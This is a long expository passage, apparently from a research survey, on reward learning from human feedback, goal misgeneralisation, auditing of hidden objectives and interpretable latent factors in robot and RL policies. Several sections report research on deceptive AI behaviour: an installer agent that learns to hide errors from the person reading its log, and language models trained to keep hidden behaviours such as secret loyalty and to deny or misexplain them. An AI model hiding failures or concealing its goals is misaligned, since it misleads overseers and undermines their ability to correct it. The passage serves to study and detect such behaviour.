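The model's average prediction loss was 0.151, where zero would be a perfect match with the observed frequencies. Giving all three outcomes equal probability produced a loss of 0.368. When the researchers fitted the model only to agents with one training stage, its loss on agents with two was 0.185, about half that of the equal-probability guess. The model picked the favourite object in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% once the researchers removed the "neither" outcomes. Removing them cannot change which object an agent reached more often,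 so the drop probably comes from objects the agent seldom reached, because small differences between them then count as clear preferences.

A version that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well, with a loss of 0.153. The content of an agent's training was therefore much more predictive than its order.

The study supports prediction only for one network design, one algorithm, one training run per agent and at most two stages. Its similarities came from hundreds of agents on closely related tasks, but a developer with a single large robot policy has no comparable collection to learn from.

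### When the person cannot see what matters

Feedback can also fail when a run looks good and the person judges it correctly on the evidence they have. The 2017 raters, for example, could not see torque in their videos. Lang and colleagues mention evaluators who misinterpreted the movements of a simulated robot hand.

Let G be the true total reward of a run and G_obs the total the person expects after seeing only part of it. Standard training on comparisons then produces a policy with the highest average G_obs, whatever happens to G. Lang and colleagues define two resulting failures by comparison with the truly best policy:

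- Deceptive inflation: the policy makes the person overestimate its runs by more, on average, and looks better to them.
- Overjustification: the policy makes the person underestimate its runs by less, but achieves less true reward.

Neither definition requires any intention to deceive. The researchers consider the case where the same run always gives the person the same view. They prove that if the truly best policy does not look best, any policy that does look best must show at least one of these failures.

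One of their examples is an agent that installs software while a person reads the log. The agent can redirect error messages so that a failed installation doesn't show in the log. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and take some invented values: 6 for a success, −4 for a failure with a visible error, −6 for a failure with a hidden error, and 0 for not trying. Installing with errors visible is then worth 1 on average (half of 6 plus half of −4), and installing with errors hidden is worth 0.

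The person cannot tell from an empty log whether the agent hid an error or never tried. If they think there is a 25% chance of a hidden error, they value the empty log at −1.5, which is better than a visible failure. Hiding errors then looks worth 2.25 on average, compared with 1 for reporting them, so feedback trains the agent to hide errors. Feedback stops favouring hiding only if the person thinks the chance of a hidden error is above two thirds, because an empty log then looks worse than an error message. In another example, too much suspicion leads an agent to print long logs the person would rather not read, to prove that an installation worked.

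A training system could try to account for what the person cannot see. Lang and colleagues show that doing so sometimes recovers the true reward, but may leave an ambiguity that no number of comparisons can remove. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent arranged to hide errors. People's choices therefore reveal only an average value for the two cases, and a reward function that strongly favours hiding errors can fit those choices perfectly.

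In four small tests with simulated people, accounting for the people's limited view led to the best policy three times, while standard training never did. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that an ambiguity would remain. The method also requires knowing what people believe when they see an empty log, which the researchers supplied in their tests. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends the problem to people who have all the observations but cannot work out what follows from them.

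### Showing trainers what the agent has learned

A trainer might give better feedback after seeing the agent's current estimate of its task. The clearest evidence comes from a case study in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), where people physically corrected a robot arm that was picking up and placing chair legs. Without a display, they sometimes misunderstood the robot's goal. In one case, the robot was reaching for the left-most leg, and the person "corrected" it towards the right-most one.

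When a screen showed what the robot had learned, people's corrections matched the robot's current subtask more often, and the robot made smaller errors when reaching for and placing the legs. People also trusted the robot more and rated it as a better learner. Higher trust is not a benefit in itself, since people might also trust a robot whose display is persuasive but inaccurate.

This is fairly direct evidence that information about a learner can improve teaching. It doesn't show that trainers benefit from seeing a neural network's activations, because the screen displayed something people could already interpret. Other researchers have proposed more natural displays. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) uses a robot's gaze to give the teacher feedback during a lesson, and *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher* (2020) describes an experiment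 with simulated emotions based on the robot's learning process.

### How far varied situations help

The simplest response to the problem of the cheese and the corner is to move the cheese during training, and this often works. In *CoinRun*, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere.

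Agents needed more variation in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around the corner, agents improved but kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Evidently, no single percentage of varied situations works for every task.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few varied situations may not be enough. Suppose the reward for a maze lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner then falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible average reward, so training that ends within 0.01 of that average can leave the policy in place.

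An alternative is to select mazes by regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a maze and the reward the policy gets there. A policy that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere, so an adversarial program that searches for high regret will keep choosing those mazes. Nobody has to guess which wrong goal the policy has learned. In theory, if training brings the worst-case regret close enough to its minimum, the policy will be nearly optimal under any mixture of the available mazes.

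In one test, ordinary training succeeded only once about 10% of mazes had the cheese away from the corner. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. The strongest version succeeded in all three test environments even when only one maze in 100,000 separated the intended goal from the wrong one. But it used a program that solved each maze to find the best possible reward. When the same adversary had to estimate that reward from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training on a task with keys and chests.

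The guarantee also depends on whether training can produce the revealing situation and reward it correctly. If no training maze had the cheese elsewhere, success depended on whether the adversary's edits could create one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used programmed rewards, so their results don't show how well people would judge the unusual situations an adversary selects. People may be least sure what they want, or least able to see what happened, in those situations.

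Collecting labels throughout training has a narrower effect. It would have helped the *Pong* agent, but it uses only clips the policy has produced. Asking people to label the clips on which reward models disagree has the same limitation. If the cheese is always in the corner, no clip can show whether the agent is seeking the cheese or the corner.

Each new test can also leave other goals indistinguishable. Moving the cheese away from the corner shows whether the agent goes to the cheese or to the corner, but if the cheese is the only yellow object in every maze, the test doesn't show whether the agent goes to the cheese or to yellow things in general.

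### Searching for a hidden objective

Two policies that behave alike in every test may still differ inside. Examining a network's internals could therefore reveal differences that the tests miss, provided people can interpret what they find. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which an auditor tries to discover something deliberately trained into a model.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave teams different access to a language model and had them search it for a hidden objective. Comparing only a few teams gives weak evidence about the effect of access, because a team may succeed through skill or luck. Automated auditors can repeat the search hundreds of times.

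*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the target's internals. It used another language model to write many texts for the target to continue, which in effect produced more varied situations.

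Tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, gave little benefit on any kind of model. Adding a direction meant to make the model more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

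Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced relevant evidence in separate tests but did not improve the investigation, because the agent rarely used the tools, could not pick out the useful results, or did not turn those results into a correct guess.

A model's own explanations can also make tools that examine its internals look more useful than they are, or make them unnecessary. To control for this, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by known rules, each using up to four of ten pieces of information. Some models were also trained to explain their rule correctly, some were trained to explain it falsely, and the rest were not trained to explain it. An auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict the others.

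When explanations were correct, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When explanations were missing or false, tools that measured how strongly each piece of information affected the decision improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Many of the unhelpful tools mostly detected which information was present and, to a much lesser extent, which of it determined the answer.

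Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add for an auditor who makes the best use of the evidence:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

I is the information the tool gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from the examples, any explanation and the new case itself. If I is zero, the tool cannot help the auditor predict that decision, however much it reveals about the network. If I is 0.02 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the tool can raise the auditor's accuracy by at most ten percentage points.

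These results concern language models that researchers deliberately trained to behave in particular ways. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results can vary a lot with the training method, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. The auditors also had to apply their tools to finished networks that were not trained to be interpretable.

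## Training a policy to have readable latent factors

A developer can try to train a policy so that some of its factors are readable from the start, instead of searching a finished network for them. Yang and colleagues did this in 2018 with the action-conditional β-VAE, which trains the policy together with a network that predicts the effects of the agent's actions. This design produced the factors behind the Half-Cheetah's backflip. More recent designs give people or learning algorithms settings for whole policies, driving styles, or the parts of the world a robot can move.

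### One encoder for two jobs

The 2018 network consists of an encoder, a policy and a decoder. Each training example passes through them in five steps:

1. The encoder turns the state into two numbers for each of n factors, a mean μ and a spread σ.
2. The policy reads all 2n numbers and chooses an action.
3. For each factor, the program draws a value z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, spread 1).
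4. The program adds the m numbers that make up the action to the first m values of z, where m is smaller than n.
5. The decoder receives the resulting n values and predicts the next state.

In the Atari game *Breakout*, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. The network for this game had five factors and four action numbers, which are added to the first four factors. If z is (0.2, −0.4, 1.1, 0, 0.7) and the action is (0, 1, 0, 0), the decoder receives (0.2, 0.6, 1.1, 0, 0.7). Because it receives only the sum, raising the second factor by 1 has the same effect on its prediction as raising the second action number by 1. Training therefore tends to fill the first four factors with things the player controls and leave the fifth for everything else. In the trained network, the first four factors covered things like the paddle's movements, and the fifth covered the bricks and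 the scoreboard together.

People can vary one factor and look at the screens the decoder predicts. Yang and colleagues argue that these screens also indicate what the policy would do if someone changed the factor's mean, since changing μ is almost equivalent to changing z. But the policy takes μ and σ directly as input, and no term in the training objective requires it to choose the second action more often when the second mean rises. Testing whether the screens predict the policy's behavior therefore requires changing μ in a running agent.

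### What α and β control

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, compresses data into a few noisy latent values and reconstructs the data from them. The β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, puts a heavier penalty on the information that passes through those values, which encourages the network to keep independent properties in separate factors. Yang and colleagues replaced reconstruction of the current state with prediction of the next one:

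L_AC = average of ln p(next state | z + action) − β × penalty

They added this to the ordinary policy gradient objective, L_policy:

L_total = L_policy + α × L_AC

Training maximises the total, although the paper calls L_AC a loss. The penalty measures how far the distribution of each factor lies from a standard normal distribution. For one factor, it is

penalty = ½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A factor with mean 0 and spread 1 in every state incurs no penalty, but its value is noise that carries no information. Suppose the encoder gives a factor a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5. The penalty is ½ × (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or 0.82. With β at 20 it becomes 16.4, so the factor is worth using only if it raises the log-probability of the correct next state by more than 16.4. If β is too high, the network discards useful information and its predictions get worse.

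α has a different role. It multiplies the prediction term and the penalty alike, so it does not change the balance between them. It determines how strongly both affect the encoder compared with the pursuit of reward. On the Atari games, α was 0.001 and β was 10, so the same factor would reduce the total objective by only 0.008. This protects the agent's performance, but it also means that if a tangled representation earns more reward, the readability objective may be too weak to prevent it.

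Yang and colleagues do not compare their agents' reward with that of ordinary agents, so their results do not show whether readability reduced performance.

### Scores on a task with known answers

To test whether the factors were separate, the researchers built a task in which they knew every property of the scene. Each image contained a heart and a square. The square changed randomly at every step, while actions moved the heart vertically or horizontally, rotated it or resized it. The actions were random combinations of these changes, so the scores assess the encoder and decoder without a policy that is optimizing for reward.

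The scores follow a method that Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams published in 2018. Disentanglement is high if each factor helps to predict only one property of the scene, and completeness is high if each property depends on only one factor. Both scores range from 0 to 1. With four properties, a factor that helped equally to predict two of them would score 0.5 for disentanglement.

| Network | β | Disentanglement | Completeness |
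|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE, no actions | 1 | 0.120 | 0.155 |
| β-VAE, no actions | 20 | 0.133 | 0.231 |
| With actions | 1 | 0.233 | 0.288 |
| With actions | 20 | 0.390 | 0.405 |

Raising β alone improved disentanglement by only 0.013, adding actions alone improved it by 0.113, and doing both improved it by 0.270. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the actions. Separating factors requires some assumption beyond the data, and connecting each kind of action to a particular factor supplied one.

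The comparison favours the networks that received actions, because the others had to predict where the heart would go without the movement command as input. Even the best score, 0.390, indicates a lot of mixing between factors. Yang and colleagues also warn that their scores may not be strictly comparable with those in Eastwood and Williams's work.

### Naming factors by trying them

The researchers swept one factor at a time on four simulated robots and recorded how much each number in the robot's next state varied. Factors tied to actions produced larger changes than the others. This shows that the tied factors affect movement, but not that each has a distinct effect.

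Yang and colleagues concede that these factors were harder to interpret visually than those for the shapes and the Atari games. They suggest this is because an action sets the torques of all the joints, and moving one joint probably affects the whole body. "More torque on the back thigh" clearly describes an action, but its effect depends on the robot's posture and on what the other joints are doing.

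In the sweeps that led to the backflip, the researchers changed the means directly in running agents, varying one tied factor from −5 to 5 while the rest stayed at zero. They named the factors after the movements they saw, most of which involved several joints at once. Because only one factor varied at a time, the sweeps could not show what two factors would do together. The paper does not report whether other viewers would have chosen the same names.

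The sweep also went far beyond the values that the penalty favours. A standard normal distribution produces a value below −5 or above 5 about once in 1.7 million draws. On the shapes task, the researchers swept only from −2 to 2, which covers about 95% of draws. It is hard to judge how unusual the robots' settings were for the trained policy, because a small α pulls the means only weakly towards zero and the paper does not give the means' range in normal operation. If the means stayed close to zero, most of the sweep put the policy into conditions that never occurred in training, where its behaviour could be discovered only by testing.

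### Searching a space of whole policies

The factors in the 2018 network describe a single moment, so a person has to keep setting them as the robot moves. *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (Li, Rozada and Ribeiro, 2026) represents a whole policy as one list of 32 numbers, which stays the same throughout a run.

An encoder reads 32 pairs of states and actions from a policy's run, in any order, and estimates the list. A decoder, which is itself a policy, uses the list and the current state to choose an action. Other small networks use the list to predict the total reward the policy will earn on each of several measures. For the Half-Cheetah, the measures are forward speed and energy use, which counts as a negative reward.

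The training data came from about 500 policies for each robot. Li and colleagues trained agents with different weightings of the measures and kept both partly trained and finished versions, so that the space would include mediocre behaviour too.

A VAE alone can reproduce these policies, but it does not arrange them in a useful order. The researchers therefore added a loss that places policies with similar returns close together. For policies i and j it is

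loss = −ln [exp(−d_ij) / Σ exp(−d_il)]

Here d is the distance between two policies in the learned space, and the sum runs over j and every other policy l whose return differs from i's by at least as much as j's does. Suppose policy A earns 6,000, B earns 5,500 and C earns 2,000. If B is at distance 1 from A and C is at distance 3, the loss for the pair A and B is 0.13, ignoring a scaling constant. If the distances are swapped, the loss is 2.13, and training pulls B closer to A and pushes C away.

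Once the latent space is organised, a person can request a behaviour by specifying the returns it should have. In one example, the search starts from a fast but wasteful policy with a speed return of about 8,000 and an energy return of about −4,000. The person asks for a speed return of 6,000 and an energy return no worse than −3,000. An algorithm follows the predicted returns through the space until it finds a point that meets both conditions, and the decoder then runs the policy at that point without further training.

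Over 100 such requests for the Half-Cheetah, the full method did much better than versions without some of its parts:

| Method | Search succeeded | Miss from speed target | Breach of energy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98% | 11.67% | 0.13% |
| VAE without ordering | 11% | 40.8% | 44.13% |
| VAE that separates policies but does not order them | 55% | 25.47% | 8.93% |
| Ordering without the VAE's noise | 62% | 12.44% | 3.56% |

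The success rate depends on the method's own predictions of return, while the other two columns come from running the policies. A search that succeeded according to the predictions could still miss the speed target by about 12%, or 700 points on a target of 6,000, when the policy was run. The predictions were also much less accurate for policies outside the training data. A linear model that predicted returns from the 32 numbers had an average squared error of 0.029 on training policies and 0.201 on new ones, on a scale where always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

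The search has to stay close to known policies. When Li and colleagues let it move freely, the predicted returns drifted from the real ones and the decoder stopped producing coherent behaviour. They prevented this by restricting each step to directions in which nearby training policies differ. Yang and colleagues did not use such a restriction when they swept factors to −5 and 5.

The 32 numbers have no names, but the person steering needs only the measures of return, whose meaning is known before training. They can set a new limit on energy use without retraining, but a new kind of request, such as keeping the robot's head off the ground, would require at least a new network to predict it.

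The encoder needs only states and actions, so it can represent an opaque agent whose weights are unavailable. However, people can then steer only the decoder's imitation, and the original agent stays unchanged. For the Half-Cheetah, the imitations' returns were mostly within 10% of the originals'.

### Settings for simulated drivers

Engineers who test self-driving cars in simulation want to specify how the other road users behave. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives each simulated road user four settings: safety, map compliance, speed and acceleration. The agents learn by imitating recorded traffic rather than by trial and error, but the settings come from rewards of the kind used in reinforcement learning.

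Each reward is a sum of penalties, so a higher speed setting makes the agent slower. For a recorded driver, the program adds up the penalties over the next eight seconds, subtracts the average for that scene and puts the four totals on a common scale. Subtracting the average prevents the program from treating a driver as careful merely because the road was easy. The label for each setting is then

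λ = standardised return + ε

where ε is again standard normal noise. A driver whose speed return is one standard deviation above average gets a label that is 1 on average. Since the noise varies as much as the returns do, about half of the variation in the labels is random.

During training, the program hides some or all of the labels from the network that generates the movements. An operator can therefore set one factor later and leave the others open. At each stage of generation, the program can also exaggerate the effect of a setting:

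movement = unset + (1 + w) × (set − unset)

"Set" is the network's output with the operator's setting, and "unset" is its output without it. When w is 1.5, the difference between them is multiplied by 2.5.

| Setting raised to 1 | Change in its own return, w = 0 | w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | +0.29 | +0.66 |
| Map compliance | +0.24 | +0.61 |
| Speed | +3.21 | +8.15 |
| Acceleration | +4.19 | +8.76 |

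Each setting moved its own return in the intended direction. The returns have different scales, so the table does not show which setting changes driving most. Lu and colleagues write that the unsteered model has near-zero responses on all four measures, but they list −3.33 for speed and +4.77 for acceleration and do not explain the discrepancy. The +4.77 is higher than the acceleration setting's effect when that setting is not exaggerated, so it is unclear how much the setting achieves by itself.

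A large effect can also mean that steering has made agents stall. In an early version of the system, the speed setting had six times its effect in the main model because 76% of the steered agents stalled. In the main model, steered agents kept about 95% of the speed of the recorded traffic. Raising the speed setting from 1 to 5 increased its effect only from 8.15 to 14.10, while more agents stalled and the retained speed fell to 89.1%. The map setting had less effect at 5 than at 1.

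The safety setting depended on which drivers the program labelled. At first it gave safety labels only to drivers who came within 5 metres of another object or within 6 seconds of a collision, and the resulting setting had no clear effect (+0.21 ± 0.22). The researchers then labelled everyone and multiplied each risk by

exp(−distance / 2 m) × exp(−time to collision / 3 s)

A risk 2 metres and 3 seconds away keeps about 14% of its weight, and more distant risks count for gradually less. With these labels, the safety setting had an effect of +0.66 ± 0.10 while agents kept 97.9% of the recorded speed, so they did not become safer mainly by driving slowly.

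Raising the "map compliance" setting improved the return that the researchers had used to define it, but did not improve two simpler measures. The effect was −0.12 on a measure of leaving the road and about zero on distance from the centre of the lane. The setting's name could therefore mislead operators, since raising it would do little or nothing to keep cars on the road.

Lu and colleagues' agents scored 0.71 for realism on a public benchmark, compared with 0.79 for the best system, which does not offer such settings. The systems differ in many other ways, so the gap does not measure how much realism is lost by adding the settings. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to agents colliding and leaving the road as errors build up over eight seconds.

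### Actions that each move one part of the world

A robot with two arms, a mobile base and a movable camera has so many joints that learning by trial and error on the real machine is slow and dangerous. *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) first uses a crude simulator to train a network that turns a few latent actions into sequences of joint commands. A second policy then learns the real task by choosing latent actions based on camera images.

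The developer begins by listing parts of the world, such as the camera's direction, contact with a table and the position of the base. Each part gets one latent factor with a few possible settings. Training maximises, over all the factors,

Σ [I(Sᵢ; Zᵢ) − λ × I(S₋ᵢ; Zᵢ)]

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Zᵢ is the factor's setting, Sᵢ is the part it should control, and S₋ᵢ is everything else. The λ here is a weight, which Hu and colleagues recommend keeping small, for example 0.1.

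Mutual information is hard to compute, so two more networks predict the factor's setting, one from Sᵢ and the other from S₋ᵢ. The reward for each factor is ln q − λ ln q′, where q and q′ are the probabilities that the first and second networks assign to the correct setting.

Suppose a factor has four settings and λ is 0.1. If the setting can be inferred with probability 0.9 from the factor's own part of the world, but only with the chance probability of 0.25 from the rest, the reward is 0.03. If it can also be inferred with probability 0.9 from the rest, the reward falls to −0.09. If the factor controls nothing and both probabilities are 0.25, the reward is −1.25. Failing to control the intended part therefore lowers the reward about ten times as much as disturbing everything else. Hu and colleagues chose this balance because some parts cannot move independently, such as when a robot must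 use one object to move another.

With these latent actions, a two-armed mobile robot needed less than an hour of real-world practice, and no demonstrations, to learn tasks that required contact with objects. One task was to sweep up rubbish while looking at the objects and keeping a bag close. This is evidence that separate factors help a learning algorithm. The experiments did not test whether a person could steer the robot with these factors, and the policy that chooses the latent actions from images is still opaque.

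Listing the parts of the world by hand is not always possible, especially when the agent receives only images. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, try to discover the controllable parts by comparing each action with doing nothing. Their example is a lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. Suppose the lamp is on at the next moment with probability 0.95 if someone presses the power switch and 0.05 if nobody does, while warm light has a probability of 0.5 either way. The ratio for a lamp that is on and warm is then

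(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5) = 19

Colour cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the property the switch controls. Training a network to learn these ratios for every action favours putting power and colour in separate factors.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method recovers the controllable variables, but only up to their order and an invertible change of scale. For example, the third factor might represent power, with "on" as −2.7. One condition is that each action affects at most one learned factor, and the researchers conjecture that their training objective encourages this. In pixel versions of three simple grid tasks, their method matched factors to true variables better than earlier methods did.

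The Half-Cheetah would be a poor fit for the method, which needs a fixed list of separate actions. Its torques are continuous, and a torque on one joint can move much of the body. Yang and colleagues gave the same reason for why they had trouble reading the robots' factors.

### Names given before and after training

The designs leave different amounts of interpretation to people:

| Design | Fixed before training | To be found out afterwards |
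|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Which factor belongs to which action | What movement each factor produces |
| Li and colleagues | The measures of return that order the space | What any single number in the list means |
| Lu and colleagues | The name and formula of every setting | Whether driving changes as the name suggests |
| Hu and colleagues | Which part of the world each factor moves | What each setting does to that part |
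| Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues | How many factors there are | Which variable each one represents, and on what scale |

Hu and colleagues can also fix some settings in advance by giving the robot target values for particular parts of the world. A concept bottleneck goes further by forcing all information through named quantities before the agent acts.

Naming a factor in advance saves people from having to vary each factor and watch how the agent's behaviour changes, but the map setting shows that they still have to test whether the factor does what its name suggests. Naming factors in advance also limits control to properties the developer thought of. If a maze agent has settings for speed and energy use, neither setting will reveal that it is heading for the corner instead of the cheese. Factors that people name afterwards might reveal such an unexpected property, but only if the network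 represents it in a separate factor and somebody recognises it.

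## Finding latent factors in a policy already trained

Developers usually have to work with policies that nobody trained to be interpretable. If they have the weights, they can record the activations while the policy runs, look for ones that vary with something recognisable, and change those to see how the agent's behaviour changes.

### Matching units to movements

Neuroscientists have mapped the motor cortex of primates by stimulating points in it with electricity and watching which movements follow. Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, made similar maps of trained policies. Their method has four steps:

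1. Run the policy for a few episodes (five in the experiments) and record the output of every unit, along with measurements of the body such as its speed and turning rate.
2. Convert each recording into a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency in successive, overlapping windows of 64 steps.
3. Add up the differences between each unit's spectrogram and each measurement's, and pair every measurement with the unit that differs least from it.
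4. Overwrite the output of a paired unit with a constant while the agent runs.

Comparing frequencies ignores any delay between a unit and a movement. A unit that rises and falls with the robot's turning rate matches it no better than a unit that does the exact opposite. To find out which way to push, the researchers measure the delay at the dominant frequency as a phase p, between −π and π, and calculate

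ρ = 1 − |2p| / π

If the two signals rise and fall together, p is 0 and ρ is 1, so a positive output should increase the measurement. If they are half a cycle apart, ρ is −1, so a negative output should increase it. If they are a quarter of a cycle apart, ρ is 0 and the method gives no direction. The constant written into the unit is cρ, and people usually find a suitable c by trial and error.

Some behaviours require activating several units at once. Li, Peng and colleagues made Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot that had learned only to move forward, do a backflip by activating the units paired with height, pitch and knee force. Cassie's network had not been trained to be readable, unlike that of the Half-Cheetah that flipped in 2018. But the evidence is again a demonstration without a success rate.

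The driving experiment is more informative. The researchers trained the policy on 50 simulated maps with light traffic and tested it on 20 unfamiliar maps with about three times as many cars, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Five licensed drivers shared control with the policy, either by steering and accelerating themselves or by pressing keys that activated the units for speed and distance from the side of the road.

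| Driver | Success rate | Collisions per run | Steps with human input per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 75% | 3.37 | 0 |
| Policy, with people taking the controls | 92% | 0.32 | 30.6 |
| Policy, with people activating units | 95% | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| People alone | 95% | 0.47 | 405.6 |

Most of the improvement in success came from having a person involved at all, since ordinary takeover already raised the success rate to 92%. Activating units mainly saved effort. The saving is probably smaller than the figures in the last column, because a unit stays overwritten for a while after the key press and the count excludes the time people spent watching the road. The success rate of a second policy, trained with a different algorithm, also rose from 75% to 95% when people activated its units, but with more collisions than under ordinary takeover (0.80 per run versus 0.42).

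People could also supply information the policy lacked. A simulated four-legged robot had learned to walk on uneven ground with no sensors for its surroundings, so it walked into trees when the researchers put it in a forest. When a person activated the policy's units for turning and speed, the robot's average distance rose from 6.55 to 16.94. A robot with vision that had trained in the forest reached 18.64.

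In another test, an automatic controller used the turning unit in a robot's policy to make the robot follow a target heading. It was about as precise as a controller that gave the policy ordinary turning commands. However, this policy had been trained to obey such commands, which may have made its turning unit unusually clear.

These comparisons show that people can steer a policy through the units the method selects. None of them includes randomly chosen units, so they don't show how much the frequency matching helps to find such units. All the experiments took place in simulation, with policies that receive lists of numbers instead of images.

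### Following the cheese inside a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, examines one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks. This network goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. It receives images as input and has 3.5 million weights.

The researchers first tried to predict the network's choice from the layout of the maze. Using three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the two routes part, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for walking distance. An agent that had learned to collect cheese as quickly as possible would consider only the walking distance.

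About halfway through the network, 32,768 activations form 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. The researchers looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 channels with high values near the cheese.

To test whether the channels affected behaviour, they ran the network on one maze while replacing these 11 channels' values with those from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action at the point where the routes diverged in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the cheese's position, the 11% figure should have been close to zero.

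A further test used 30 mazes and averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese's position mattered only for the tracking channels. But replacing those channels had about 70% of its full effect even when the cheese hadn't moved, so they evidently affect behaviour in other ways too. The researchers concede that this result would be stronger if their hypothesis were entirely accurate.

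They then edited the network by hand. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn and calculated

score = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

Here π₁ to πₜ are the probabilities that the agent takes each step on the shortest path to the target, and t is the number of steps. The average score in 13-by-13 mazes was 0.647 with channel 55 edited and 0.695 with all 11 channels edited.

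These scores reflect the probability of a correct step, not of reaching the target. If the agent takes each step correctly with probability 0.647, it has a 1.3% chance of walking a ten-step path without a mistake, and 0.695 raises the chance to 2.6%, though it could still arrive after a detour. Placing real cheese on the target square produced higher scores than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers did not find. Targets far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach.

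Mini and colleagues also made steering vectors, which are directions added to a network's activations at a chosen strength. They made a cheese vector by taking the activations in a maze with cheese and subtracting the activations in the same maze without it. In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so.

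Both edits that worked therefore led the agent away from the cheese. Neither of the edits that might have corrected its goal misgeneralisation worked.

The cheese vector is better described as "cheese at this location" than as the agent's desire for cheese. Subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This description also explains why the vector could not make the agent keener on cheese in general.

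The study shows that people can partly control a network that nobody designed to be steered. They can redirect the agent by changing one of 32,768 numbers, but the rest of the network still processes the original image, including the position of the corner. Editing more of the relevant channels helped a little, and finding the remaining ones might help more.

### Sparse features in large robot policies

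A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs a robot's movements. These policies learn mainly by imitating demonstrations instead of by trial and error, but their networks are just as hard to interpret. Steering them with words does not always work. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) told π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, not to do a task, and it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

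Looking for one meaningful unit is less promising in a network with billions of weights, since a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder on the activations. It turns a list of activations h into a longer list of features z, sets all but a few of them to zero, and reconstructs the original:

z = largest values of (W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

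Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make ĥ as close to h as possible. Each feature has a direction d, which is one column of W₂, and the reconstruction adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by that feature's value. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), the autoencoder for a policy called OpenVLA turns 4,096 activations into 32,768 features, of which about 64 are active at a time.

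Features are unlabeled when training ends. Researchers can interpret a language model's features by looking at the texts that activate them, but a robot policy outputs movements, so Jin and colleagues looked for features that change at important moments in a task. A program simplified the path of the robot's gripper into straight segments and marked the points where they met, about four to seven per run. It then grouped similar moments using the camera image, the robot's position and the time. A feature ranked highly if its value spiked, rose or fell at moments that recurred in at least half of the runs.

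Ranking features this way still shows only that they change at the same time as the robot's behaviour. To test whether they affect it, the researchers multiplied one feature's value by α while the robot worked:

new h = h + (α − 1) × z × d

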